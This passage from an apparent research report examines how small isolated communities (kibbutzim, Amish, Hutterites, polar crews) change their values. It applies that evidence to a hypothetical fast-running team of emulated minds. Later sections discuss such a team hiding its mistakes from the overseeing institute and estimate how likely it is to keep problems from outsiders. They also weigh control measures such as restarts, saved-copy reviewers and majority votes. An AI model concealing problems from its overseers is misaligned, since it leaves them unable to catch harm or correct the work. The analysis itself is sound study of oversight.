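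Bader and colleagues found that religious communes no longer had an advantage after controlling for other factors. Larger communes, older communes, and those that owned their land were more likely to survive. A commune with twice as many members had about 39% higher odds of surviving the five years, and one that owned its land had two and a half times the odds. Joining fees and shared income made no significant difference. Missing data left only 233 communes in that analysis, and the directory the study used left out traditional monasteries and Hutterite colonies, the communities that have lasted longest.

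None of these studies measured whether a commune kept its values. The Oneida Community in New York State, whose members shared property and regarded all adults as married to each other, had given up both practices by 1881. It became a silverware company that lasted for more than a century.

### Why most kibbutzim gave up equal pay

The kibbutzim of Israel, the first of which dates from 1910, are a clearer case of a founding value that lasted for decades and then declined. Members pooled their earnings and received equal shares whatever work they did, and they mostly kept to this until the 1980s.

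Abramitzky (2008), in *The Limits of Equality*, used a financial crisis of the late 1980s, which hit some kibbutzim much harder than others, to study what had kept them sharing equally. The most productive members gained the least from sharing, so they were the most likely to leave, but anyone who left lost their part of the shared wealth. Richer kibbutzim therefore lost fewer people and stayed more equal. Ideology also helped preserve equal sharing.

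Suppose that four of the twelve settlers each produce 8 units a year, four produce 6, and four produce 4, and that anyone who left could keep what they produced. An equal share is 6, so the four most productive settlers have a reason to leave. If they do, the share falls to 5, and the middle four would be better off leaving too. But if the group also owns property that brings in 2 units a year for each member, everyone who stays gets 8, and even the most productive gain nothing by leaving. If a crisis wiped out this income, the departures would begin.

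Most kibbutzim now pay members at least partly according to their work. In *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, Abramitzky argues that they stayed equal for so long because of idealism, historical circumstances, and the way the founders designed them.

Wealth seems to have had a different effect on the Hutterites in Transylvania. Schabus traces the decline of common property there to a period when they were doing well from pottery and other crafts, and personal gain had become more important to some of them. They gave it up around 1707, when war was ravaging the region. Perhaps wealth affected them differently because a craftsman who leaves can keep his skill and his customers, while a kibbutz member who leaves can't take a share of the orchards.

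### Those who leave and those who fail

Departures can stabilise or undermine a community's values. Among the Amish, the 15% who leave probably include many of those who would otherwise have pressed for cars and high schools. The same process helped make Peoples Temple more extreme, because doubters left while Jones kept raising his demands. The Amish and Hutterites have no equivalent of Jones. They choose ministers partly by lot, and the ministers do ordinary work and must follow rules that predate them.

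A community can sustain itself while 15% of its children leave only if families are large. An Amish couple with seven children keeps about six, so the population triples in a generation. If couples had two children each, the same rate of departure would cut the population almost in half in four generations. A group of twelve settlers could lose one or two dissenters, but would struggle to launch a boat if a few more left.

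Looking only at the communities that survived also makes stability seem more common than it was. Nearly 1,300 Hutterites moved to North America in the 1870s, but only about 400 lived in colonies. The others took private farms, and most of their descendants joined the Mennonites, another Anabaptist church, and then blended into American society. Today's Hutterites descend mostly from those 400. About two-thirds of the American Amish chose a more modern path in the 1860s, and that branch is no longer Amish. The last Amish congregation in Europe merged with the Mennonites in 1937.

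If 86% of modern religious communes survive any given five years, only about one in twenty will last a century. At the secular rate of 78%, fewer than one in a hundred will. These figures are too low because older communes are less likely to fail than new ones, but most communes still disappear. Studying only those that lasted a century would therefore make communes seem misleadingly good at keeping their way of life.

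These cases show that small communities don't inevitably diverge from their founders, at least if they have written texts, regular checks and a large network of similar communities. Conformity presumably helps too, because it protects whatever the majority already does. These cases don't show that a typical small group will stay the same.

### Close to the founders or close to the neighbours

"Holding steady" can mean fidelity to founders, which is how closely a group still matches the people who started it, or similarity to outsiders, which is how closely it matches the wider society as it is now. The two are equal at the founding if the founders were typical of their society, and they diverge as that society changes.

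If settlers keep 95% of their founders' habits over sixty years while the outside society keeps only 60% of the same habits, the two will agree on about 57% of them (0.95 × 0.6), assuming the changes are unrelated. Even if the settlers kept every habit, they would agree with outsiders on no more than 60%. To stay 95% similar to outsiders, they would have to adopt most of the outside society's changes, and would then share only about 57% of their habits with their founders.

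The Amish are an example. In 1900 they didn't look very different from their neighbours, because most American farmers also worked with horses and lit their houses with lamps. Much of the difference since then arose because the neighbours bought tractors and connected their houses to the grid. Keeping their way of life took effort, and it made the Amish stand out more as their neighbours changed.

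A group can try to stay faithful to its founders in some things and resemble its neighbours in others, as the Hutterites do when they read seventeenth-century sermons and farm with modern machinery. But the founders' values can conflict with the neighbours'. Hutterite colonies elect their managers and vote on major decisions, but only baptised men can vote. Excluding women would have been unremarkable in Hutter's time, but women in Canada and the United States have voted in national elections for about a century.

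## What sets the pace: calendar time, conversation or generations

In an ordinary village, twenty-five years bring outside events, many conversations and one new generation. Because these happen together, we can't tell from the village's history which of them changed its culture. To separate them, we need cases where one happens without another. A laboratory group can have hundreds of exchanges in an afternoon, with no outside events. A panel survey, which asks the same people the same questions every few years, shows how time and conversation change adults when no new generation replaces them. How fast the culture of emulated minds would drift depends on which factor sets the pace, because they could have a century of conversation in one calendar year.

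### Conversation

If the settlers agree on a name as quickly as the players in the naming experiments did, perhaps in one evening, nearly all their other conversations that year will just confirm it. Talking more often would help the group agree sooner but wouldn't cause further change after that.

After that, the group's vocabulary grows only as fast as the group meets new things to talk about. Some of these arrive with the supply ship. Others come from the group's own life, such as a quarrel or a joke about the generator, and a group with a faster pace of life will have more of them per calendar year.

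Shorthand, nicknames and the routines of a shared kitchen probably change quickly and then level off. First opinions on a new issue probably do too, because a group soon runs out of new arguments. Accents also seem to depend on how much people hear each other, but the Antarctic recordings suggest that each word an adult hears shifts their accent very little.

When habits spread by random copying, new ones replace old ones at a steady rate per round of copying, so the change does not level off. A group that fits ten times as many rounds into a year will replace ten times as many habits in that year. This holds only for habits where people gain nothing by matching each other, such as how they decorate a mug.

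Conversation alone seems to change values much less. The six men in the Mars-105 simulation spent 105 days together, and their values did not become more alike.

### Generations

In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running national questionnaire, dropped the question. This may be because older people died and younger ones with other views replaced them. If adult life runs from 18 to about 80, nearly half of all adults are replaced in thirty years. But if supporters had been spread evenly across the ages and none of the new adults had agreed with them, about 20% of adults would still have been in favour. So either the supporters were mostly old, or many people changed their minds.

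To find out how often adults change their minds, Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used 183 questions from the same survey. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey followed three panels of adults, questioning each person three times over four years. If a woman says yes in 2008 and no in 2010 because she has changed her mind, she should say no again in 2012. If one of those answers was a slip or a passing mood, her third answer is equally likely to match either.

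Kiley and Vaisey express this as a weight, φ. It is 0.5 when the first and second answers predict the third equally well, and it approaches 1 when only the second matters. For most questions it was between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If none of them had really changed their minds, about half, or 129, should have kept the new answer the third time, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the sign of lasting change. That is probably too low, because 147 would also have kept the new answer if 37 people had really changed their minds and the other 220 had split evenly. The true share may be nearer 1.6%.

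Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change in less than 1% of people on most questions and in no more than 5% on any. They found no sign of lasting change on 75 questions, including many about abortion, race, gender and civil liberties.

Age made a consistent difference on 22 questions, and on most of these younger people made more of the lasting changes. Views on whether people can be trusted, for example, seemed to settle by about 30. Changes in habits that involve other people or physical objects, such as going to church, joining a political party or owning a gun, were also more likely to last. A person who starts going to church makes friends there who will notice if they stop.

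In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) analysed each question separately in each panel, which gave 536 cases. The settled pattern fitted better in 71% of them and lasting change in 16%, and the rest were unclear. Only the questions about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home showed lasting change in all three panels.

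If 1% of people permanently change their minds on a given question every two years, we would expect 0.6 such changes among the twelve settlers over ten years. On most questions, nobody would have changed their mind. Even at 5%, we would expect only three changes.

That estimate is probably too low for settlers, because the Americans in these panels mostly kept their surroundings, while the settlers would lose theirs. The 2020 method also can't detect a shift that moves everybody the same way, which might happen to twelve people in one hut.

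Longer panel studies show somewhat more change. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch 2023) used six long-running surveys and found lasting changes in adults' attitudes and values, though these were small compared with the stable differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, which covered 609 survey items from five countries, also found that change within a person was common but generally small. It was less common among American college graduates than among other Americans, so a team of highly educated specialists might change more slowly than most people.

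### When a person's whole life changes

*Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) compared people who went through one of six life events with people who didn't, using surveys from Germany, Switzerland and Britain, some of which had followed people for decades. The events were marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. None had a substantial effect on 40 measures of political belief, whatever the person's age at the time or interest in politics.

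Moving to another country changes more of a person's life at once than starting a new job does. *Value stability and change during self-chosen life transitions* compares police recruits, students and Poles who moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited the life they had chosen, and the migrants showed the clearest sign of values adapting afterwards. The settlers' move is more like migration than a new job, but they would also have chosen it, so their values would differ from those at home before they had talked to each other.

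Some values are also less stable than others. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* reports on Australian adults who answered the same questions two years apart. Of the values tested, power shifted the most and self-direction the least. Power also rose among the Danish soldiers in Greenland and the space station crews, so part of what looks like an effect of isolation may be that value's usual instability.

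According to *Value incoherence precedes value change*, values change more readily in childhood and adolescence, and the rate slows as adulthood approaches. Adults' values sometimes shift after immigration or a terrorist attack, but the shift may not last. If the settlers have children, upbringing will probably affect the children's values more than any amount of conversation will affect their parents'.

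Culture tends to change as new generations replace old ones, but it can change faster. Aum Shinrikyo's senior members came to accept murder within five years, before any new generation had taken over, though a survey of ordinary Americans would hardly ever include such people.

### Events from outside

Some attitudes change quickly across a whole society, usually around a major event. Answers to all six of Kiley and Vaisey's questions on gay rights showed lasting change, at a time when Democratic leaders, including President Obama, came out in favour of gay marriage. Views on legalising marijuana had also changed a great deal in recent years, but mainly because younger people replaced older ones. Confidence in the leaders of the executive branch had a φ of 0.95 in the panel that spanned the change of president and 0.57 in the next panel.

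A group that left the United States in 2006 and heard no news would have missed all of this, so its views on gay marriage would probably have fallen further behind those at home every year.

Larger shocks can change basic values. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* lists earlier studies that found changes after serious illness, the 2006 war in Lebanon, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a military mission in Afghanistan. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* reports that Schwartz, whose questionnaire the polar and space studies used, attributes value change in adults to physical ageing as well as to events in society and in a person's own life.

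Some of these causes depend on calendar time and others on the time a community lives through. A team that lived a century in one calendar year would face only one year's worth of wars and pandemics, but a century's worth of its own quarrels, accidents and bereavements.

### Rates of change, and why short studies find fast ones

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared how fast human technologies and animal bodies have changed. The technologies changed faster, even after he allowed for the length of a species' generations. He also found that change appears slower the longer the interval between two measurements, a pattern biologists had already found in animals.

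Measured rates of change are lower over longer periods because changes partly cancel out. If the width of a village's jars goes up or down by 1% at random each year, it will have moved by 1% after one year but typically by about 10% after a hundred years, an average of 0.1% per year. If potters keep returning to a preferred width, the long-run rate will be lower still.

This is a reason not to extrapolate the short studies in this report to longer periods. The average power score of the soldiers in Greenland rose by about 0.7 points over a stay of up to 26 months. At that rate, a man could go from the bottom of the six-point scale to the top in about fifteen years, which is implausible. We can compare a rate measured over one winter with one measured over a century on Tristan da Cunha only if we allow for the difference in length.

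According to Scientific American, a 2020 study by Ben Lambert of Imperial College London and his colleagues compared pop songs, cars, medical papers and nineteenth-century novels with Darwin's finches, a snail and two kinds of moth, and found that the culture generally changed no faster than the animals. Biologists had chosen to study these animals because they hoped to observe evolution as it happened, so the species are probably among the fastest-changing animals.

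Perreault objected in Inside Science that the animals have generations of about a year. If a song and a moth change equally fast per year, the song changes some 25 times as much per human generation as the moth does per moth generation. Armand Leroi, one of Lambert's colleagues, expected computers to show very fast change, but the team had no data on them.

Lambert's team thinks much of modern culture shows little long-term change "because of the action of some constraining force", according to the Cosmos article *Modern culture actually isn't evolving that quickly*. The force is probably people's taste, since a song too different from what listeners like won't sell. Settlers would take their tastes with them, which should limit some kinds of change however much they talk.

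Both studies measured cultural change in calendar years, so neither can show whether a society that talked twice as much would change twice as fast. We would need that comparison to estimate how quickly culture would change among minds that run fast.

Simulated populations of language models can change quickly, because a round takes seconds and no generation has to grow up. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), agents playing a version of the naming game settled on shared names, but chance often had little to do with which name won. When the choice was between Q and M, they settled on M in all 40 runs, while F beat J in only 24 of 40, close to chance. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents for 15 days, identical except for the models behind the agents. The towns had clearly diverged within a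 week. In one, no agent survived the fourth day, while another passed dozens of laws and recorded no crimes. Repeated runs of each town went broadly the same way, so the differences came mostly from the models and not from drift. The towns also kept New York time and received live news, so they were still tied to the outside calendar. These agents do not have human minds or childhoods, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises caution about applying ideas from human societies to them.

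The table sorts kinds of trait by the clock that seems to matter most for each.

| Kind of trait | Clock it mainly follows | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Names for new things, private shorthand | Conversation, levelling off within hours or days | Strong, but from short experiments with strangers |
| Opinions on a newly raised issue | Conversation, mostly the first few discussions | Strong for one discussion, weak for months or years |
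| Habits that nobody needs to match | Conversation, without levelling off | Moderate for names and pottery, untested in tiny groups |
| An adult's accent | Conversation, slowly | Weak: 11 people over one winter |
| A new dialect | Generations of children | Moderate: mainly New Zealand and a few islands |
| Rules that a group enforces | No steady clock: a leader, an accident or an outside authority can change them at once | Weak: single histories |
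| Attitudes to race, gender and civil liberties | Generations | Strong for American adults over four years, weaker for people who lose their surroundings |
| Basic values | Generations, with some shift after migration or a shock | Moderate |
| Views on current politics and institutions | Events on the outside calendar | Moderate |
| Tools and technology | Calendar years in the studies so far | Strong that they change faster than animals' bodies, none on whether more conversation speeds them up |

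## A small team of emulated minds running fast

Suppose twelve people have their brains scanned, and a research institute runs the emulations as a team that designs drugs for a society living at normal speed. The emulations have comfortable virtual homes and offices, can exchange messages with people outside, and don't expect to return to their old lives.

At s = 10, the team lives through ten years in each calendar year. At s = 100, a subjective year takes less than four days, and at s = 1,000 it takes less than nine hours. If a supervisor goes home at five and comes back at nine the next morning, a team running at s = 1,000 will have lived through almost two years. In *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting an economy run by emulated workers, Hanson (2016) expects 1,000 to be a typical speed, but nobody knows which speeds will be practical.

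### Prevent the change or accept it

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered organisations staffed by many copies of one emulated person. The copies would start with the same loyalties, which their employer could examine thoroughly using psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. Different experiences might later change the copies' values, so Shulman proposed running each copy only briefly. The employer would delete each copy after a short task and use a fresh copy of the same saved state for the next one. If a job took longer to learn, the employer would save a new state after the learning and make short-lived copies of that.

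Hanson is more relaxed about change. On Overcoming Bias, he says he sees no reason to expect digital minds to drift (in his looser sense of the word) at a very different natural rate from ours, if they inherit our mixture of reluctance to change and admiration for cultural activists. They would drift further in a given number of calendar years. He thinks we should accept this if they change roughly as much as biological humans would have without them. He also thinks strict control could amount to slavery and might end in a revolt.

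Both of them expect minds that run for a long time to change. Shulman describes a way to prevent it, though he warns that the same method could sustain a permanent totalitarian state. The institute can exercise partial control over a team of twelve, letting it develop whatever slang and customs it likes while still insisting on honest reports about the drugs.

Hanson's claim about rates should hold for slang and routines, which change through conversation. Basic values change mostly from one generation to the next, and twelve adults without children won't produce a new generation. His claim is about a whole society of digital minds, so it doesn't transfer directly to one team.

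In another post, *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that capitalist competition among AIs or emulated minds would be strong enough to end cultural drift. Competition would remove teams whose habits made them unproductive, but it might miss a team that designed excellent drugs and had stopped telling anyone about its mistakes, at least until a patient came to harm.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an online post about how closely an emulated mind would share its original's goals, predicts that the two would drift apart unless someone prevented it. The emulated mind would have to keep studying its original to keep understanding what she wanted. The post suggests that running it 10,000 times faster than everything else until it went insane could break the bond between them, but that competent schemes would avoid this. A reader's comment on the post points out that his own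 values have changed in ten years, so a much faster copy of him would soon diverge from him. The American panel surveys suggest that most adults' opinions change less than his values did, but they didn't cover emulated minds living with eleven colleagues.

### Less contact per year lived

In the contact model, the share of a group's variants that come from outside eventually settles at m/(m + μ). Suppose now that a round lasts one subjective year, and that people outside supply a fixed amount of contact per calendar year, for example by answering questions every morning and holding a meeting every month. The team spreads that contact over s subjective years, so its contact rate falls to m/s while its innovation rate stays the same. The long-run share becomes:

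(m/s) / (m/s + μ)

The table uses the same illustrative rates as before, m = 0.1 and μ = 0.01. All but the long-run shares include variants the founders brought with them. All the shares are calculated for random copying and no change at home.

| Speed-up factor (s) | Share from home after 10 subjective years | After 100 subjective years | In the long run | After one calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
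| 1 | 94% | 91% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 91% | 57% | 50% | 91% |
| 100 | 90% | 39% | 9% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 1% | 1% |

Nobody has measured either rate in a real group, so the exact percentages mean little, but the pattern is more informative. The loss of contact hardly matters for the first ten subjective years, because the team hasn't invented much yet. It matters a great deal after a subjective century, which a team at s = 100 reaches in one calendar year.

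The team also waits longer for replies. If somebody outside takes a day to reply, a team at s = 100 waits 100 subjective days, and a team at s = 1,000 waits more than two and a half years. If the reply takes only 24 seconds, a team at s = 100 still waits 40 subjective minutes, as long as a crew near Mars can wait for a reply. The Mars-500 crew told mission control less and less, and the team would have the same reasons to stop asking.

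Emulated minds could slow down to talk to people outside, since Hanson expects them to be able to vary their speed. If one member spent an eight-hour day in meetings at normal speed, the other eleven would live through 33 days without them. A permanent liaison would soon know the outside better than the team and would not understand the team's shorthand. Slowing everyone down avoids this, but then nobody works at high speed during the meeting.

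Recorded material doesn't thin out in the same way. If all twelve read for two hours per subjective day, they would need 2,400 hours of new reading per calendar day at s = 100, and a large society publishes far more than that. Personal messages are harder to supply. About 30 people outside would have to work full-time to record an hour of messages for each member per subjective week. The team could therefore read as much as it liked about the outside world while almost no one there knew them. That could matter, since the Pitcairn islanders seem to have changed their religion more because of a visitor than because of a box of tracts.

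### An estimate for each layer

The figures below are this report's own estimates, based on the human cases. No source has made or tested them. They assume a team of twelve different people with little outside contact, no dominant leader and none of the remedies discussed later.

| Layer, and what the range measures | 1 subjective year | 10 subjective years | 100 subjective years | Closest human cases | Confidence |
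|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon: share of the team's working terms that a colleague outside couldn't follow | 10–30% | 25–60% | 40–90% | Merged pairs in the laboratory, Antarctic stations | Moderate at first, low later |
| Working norms: share of the original working rules that the team has dropped or changed in practice | 5–20% | 15–50% | 30–80% | Antarctic crews, Tristan da Cunha, the Amish | Moderate for the first year, low for ten, very low for a hundred |
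| Trust: chance that the team routinely keeps problems from people outside | 10–40% | 20–60% | 20–80% | Skylab, Mars-500, SIRIUS-19 | Low |
| Core values: share of members' answers to questions about values that have changed for good | 0–5% | 5–30% | 15–80% | American panel surveys, immigrants | Moderate for the first year, low for ten, very low for a hundred |

The estimate for jargon starts high because pairs in the laboratory needed only 20 rounds to develop names that confused a newcomer. After that, the team's vocabulary will grow only as fast as the team meets new things to name, and a team inventing new drugs will meet many. Ordinary English should change very little, even in a century, since new dialects seem to need children to form.

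Antarctic crews develop rules within nine months that they defend against their replacements, so some change in working norms is likely in the first year. Much of it would be harmless or even useful, like the ban on outdoor boots. After that, the ranges become very wide because the human cases differ. Tristan's islanders kept their rule against giving orders for more than a century, and the Amish have kept their main rules while changing hundreds of details. Both groups had a good reason to preserve their rules. A drug team may not have one for preserving a reporting procedure that somebody else wrote.

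Trust is the hardest layer to estimate. Phone calls in SIRIUS-19 fell by about 90% in four months without any quarrel, and the Skylab crew's complaints came to a head in six weeks. But crews on Mir showed little sign of growing steadily more estranged, so much of the loss may come early, which is why the range rises only a little after the first year. Hanson also expects emulated minds to become more trusting and agreeable as they get older. But a member who has waited 100 days for an answer could easily conclude that nobody outside cares, when the person who should answer has only gone home for the night.

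The estimate for values starts from the panel surveys. If 1% of people permanently change their minds on a question every two years, about 5% will have done so after ten years and 39% after a century. At 5% every two years, the figures are 23% and 92%. The ranges in the table differ from these figures because the surveyed Americans mostly kept the same surroundings, unlike the team, and because short studies usually overstate change over a century.

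The changes would also partly cancel out. If one member becomes more cautious and another less so, the team still wants roughly what it wanted before. After ten subjective years, a typical team would probably still have much the same aims as the institute, but it would pursue them by its own rules and describe them in words the institute no longer fully understood.

At s = 10, the ten-year column applies after one calendar year, at s = 100 after about five weeks, and at s = 1,000 after less than four days. A dominant leader could make the change much larger than any of these ranges. Aum Shinrikyo took five years to turn to murder, and a team at s = 100 would live through five years in 18 days.

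### Where the comparison with humans fails

Several differences should make emulated minds change more slowly than the human groups did. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether advanced AI could fix a society's values for millions of years, lists four reasons why human values change, which are ageing, social pressure, new information or arguments, and bodily conditions such as hunger. The institute could protect an emulated team from hunger and perhaps from the biological side of ageing. Social pressure and new arguments would remain, and nearly all the pressure would come from the other eleven members.

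A team without births or deaths also has no new learners, who account for much of the change in human values. The report lists human immortality among the conditions that might stabilise a society's values by default. Hanson expects minds to become so inflexible with experience that within a few subjective centuries they can no longer compete with younger ones. An old team might keep its values very well but be poor at designing drugs.

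The institute would presumably screen the members, as polar programmes do. Screening should exclude people who struggle with confinement, but it may also select people who think alike, and groups whose members already lean the same way tend to move further in that direction.

If the twelve were copies of one person, they would have almost no variety for drift to remove. They would also know the same arguments at first, so discussion should polarise them less. But their changes of opinion would be less likely to cancel out, because the same experience would tend to affect them all in the same way. In the earlier example of opinions that move at random, the team's average would move by one point a year instead of 0.29 if all twelve always moved together. Every member would also share any weakness in the original person's judgement.

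Other differences should make the team change faster or further. An emulated member loses a body, a home and most of their friends at once, and the only comparable human experience is emigration. Unlike astronauts and winterers, the members also have no return date, so they would have to make the virtual office their permanent home. Any customs they adopted there would have no obvious reason to fade.

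All this assumes the emulation is accurate. If it isn't, the members might change in ways we wouldn't expect from any human case.

### More members, lower speeds and pauses

The simplest remedy may be to run the team more slowly. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulated mind is roughly proportional to its speed, so the computing power for twelve people at s = 100 could instead run 120 people at s = 10, with the same total working hours per calendar year. In the illustrative model, the long-run share of habits from home rises from 9% to 50% at the slower speed. A group of 120 also takes about ten times as many rounds of copying as a group of twelve to lose half its variety.

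The extra members alone would have less effect, because how fast a group replaces its founders' habits in the long run doesn't depend on its size. But judging by the labelling experiment, a larger team would probably choose names and routines closer to those outsiders would choose.

High speed is mainly useful for work that people have to do in sequence, and even then it has limits. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay about a fictional room in which time runs faster, cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job you can't speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a project takes 100 days at normal speed, 90 of them spent thinking and ten waiting for laboratory tests, the team finishes in about 11 days at s = 100, and raising s to 1,000 saves less than one more day.

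Waiting for the tests also makes the isolation far worse if the team keeps running. At s = 100 the members would live through almost three years to do 90 days of work, and at s = 1,000 through nearly 28 years. If the institute pauses them while the tests run, they live through only the 90 days, and the project finishes at the same time. The institute can therefore pause the team whenever it is waiting for an answer, with almost no loss.

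Longer pauses, which let the outside catch up, do reduce output. A team that runs at s = 100 for one day in ten lives through ten years per calendar year, so its contact with the outside is like that of a team at s = 10. No human group can pause itself this way, so only the model and the arithmetic support this remedy. Both assume that people outside use the pause to read the team's writing and reply.

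### New members, written rules and reviewers

Under random copying, one newcomer per round keeps F_ST at about 0.30 for a group of twelve. If a round lasts a subjective year, a team at s = 100 would need a new member every three or four days. The institute couldn't scan people that quickly, but it could start copies from saved scans. A year-old scan would be nearly as good as a new one, because the outside society would hardly have changed.

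Rotation should protect values better than vocabulary, since migrants pick up local habits long before they change their deeper views. Newcomers may also help an exaggerated norm to fade, as one did in the replacement experiments. But rotation would also lose experience and cause the kind of friction that arose in winter crews and merged laboratory groups. Sending members home for a rest would be even harder, because someone who spent a calendar month at normal speed would return to a team that had lived through eight years without them.

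Written rules have helped the Hutterites and the Amish for centuries, and they might suit a fast team even better. The Amish can't stay close to both their founders and their neighbours, because the neighbours keep changing. A team at s = 100 has hardly any such conflict, because the outside world ages by only one year during the team's first subjective century. If the team stays faithful to its founding rules, it will also stay close to what the institute wants now. But a text alone didn't stop the Hutterites from abandoning common property, so the team would also need regular meetings, like the Amish councils, to compare its practice with the text. Two meetings per subjective year would mean one about every two calendar days, and the team could hold them without outside help.

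Reviewers at normal speed would struggle to keep up. The team would live through two years during a one-week inspection unless the institute paused it. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes having AI systems checked by copies of themselves that have changed less. The institute could start a saved copy of a founding member, show it how the team now works, and ask whether anything looks wrong. Unlike a Cistercian inspector, a saved copy can't have changed along with the people it inspects.

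The reviewer's opinion would still depend on what it was told. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore suggests starting several copies, giving them the evidence in different orders, and checking whether they agree. It also suggests majority votes to remove random changes. If each of eleven copies independently had a 25% chance of having changed its mind on a question, a majority would have changed only about 3% of the time. Voting can't help if the same experience has pushed all eleven in one direction.

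Reviewers would also need records that the team hadn't selected, because, as in the Moscow simulations, a fall in reported problems might only mean that the team was keeping more of them to itself. Hanson expects emulated minds to record their lives, which would solve this if the members agreed to let strangers watch the recordings.

The institute could also find out how much of the change was chance by running the same team twice from the same saved state, which nobody could do with Pitcairn. If both runs dropped the same rule, the rule probably didn't suit the work, but if only one did, chance was the more likely cause.

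### Restarts and what they cost

Restarting the team from a saved state is the only remedy that reliably undoes a change, whatever caused it. If the institute restarted the team every subjective year, the team would never get beyond the first column of the table of estimates, but it would also forget everything it had learned that year. For example, the pairs who described office pictures would go back to their slow first round.

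Hanson expects emulated workers to do most of their work through short-lived copies, often on tasks that take about a subjective hour. He estimates that this cuts costs by a factor of two or three but gives up the chance to learn from the task. That may be fine for checking a calculation, but it wouldn't work for a drug project in which each experiment depends on what went wrong in earlier ones. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly accepts that an institution can't constantly reset every system and still act competently.

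Shulman's proposal to save a new state after the learning only partly solves this. A state saved after three years of work would keep the skills the member has gained, along with any opinions the member has formed of the institute. The institute could test the member before saving, but it would have to know what to look for. The team could instead leave written notes for its next run, which would preserve many of the facts and fewer of the habits. Notes can still pass on attitudes, though, for example if the team writes that head office never reads the reports.

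As a compromise, the team could keep a few long-running members who know the project and give routine work to short-lived copies. The long-running members would still diverge, so reviewers could concentrate on them.

Restarts also raise the question of what happens to the person who has lived since the last save. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. But that copy keeps all the person's memories, while a restarted team member loses the ones formed since the last save. *AGI and Lock-in* says that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, as they would be here. Members might agree to restarts before the scan but feel differently after a year of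 making friends and changing some of their views.
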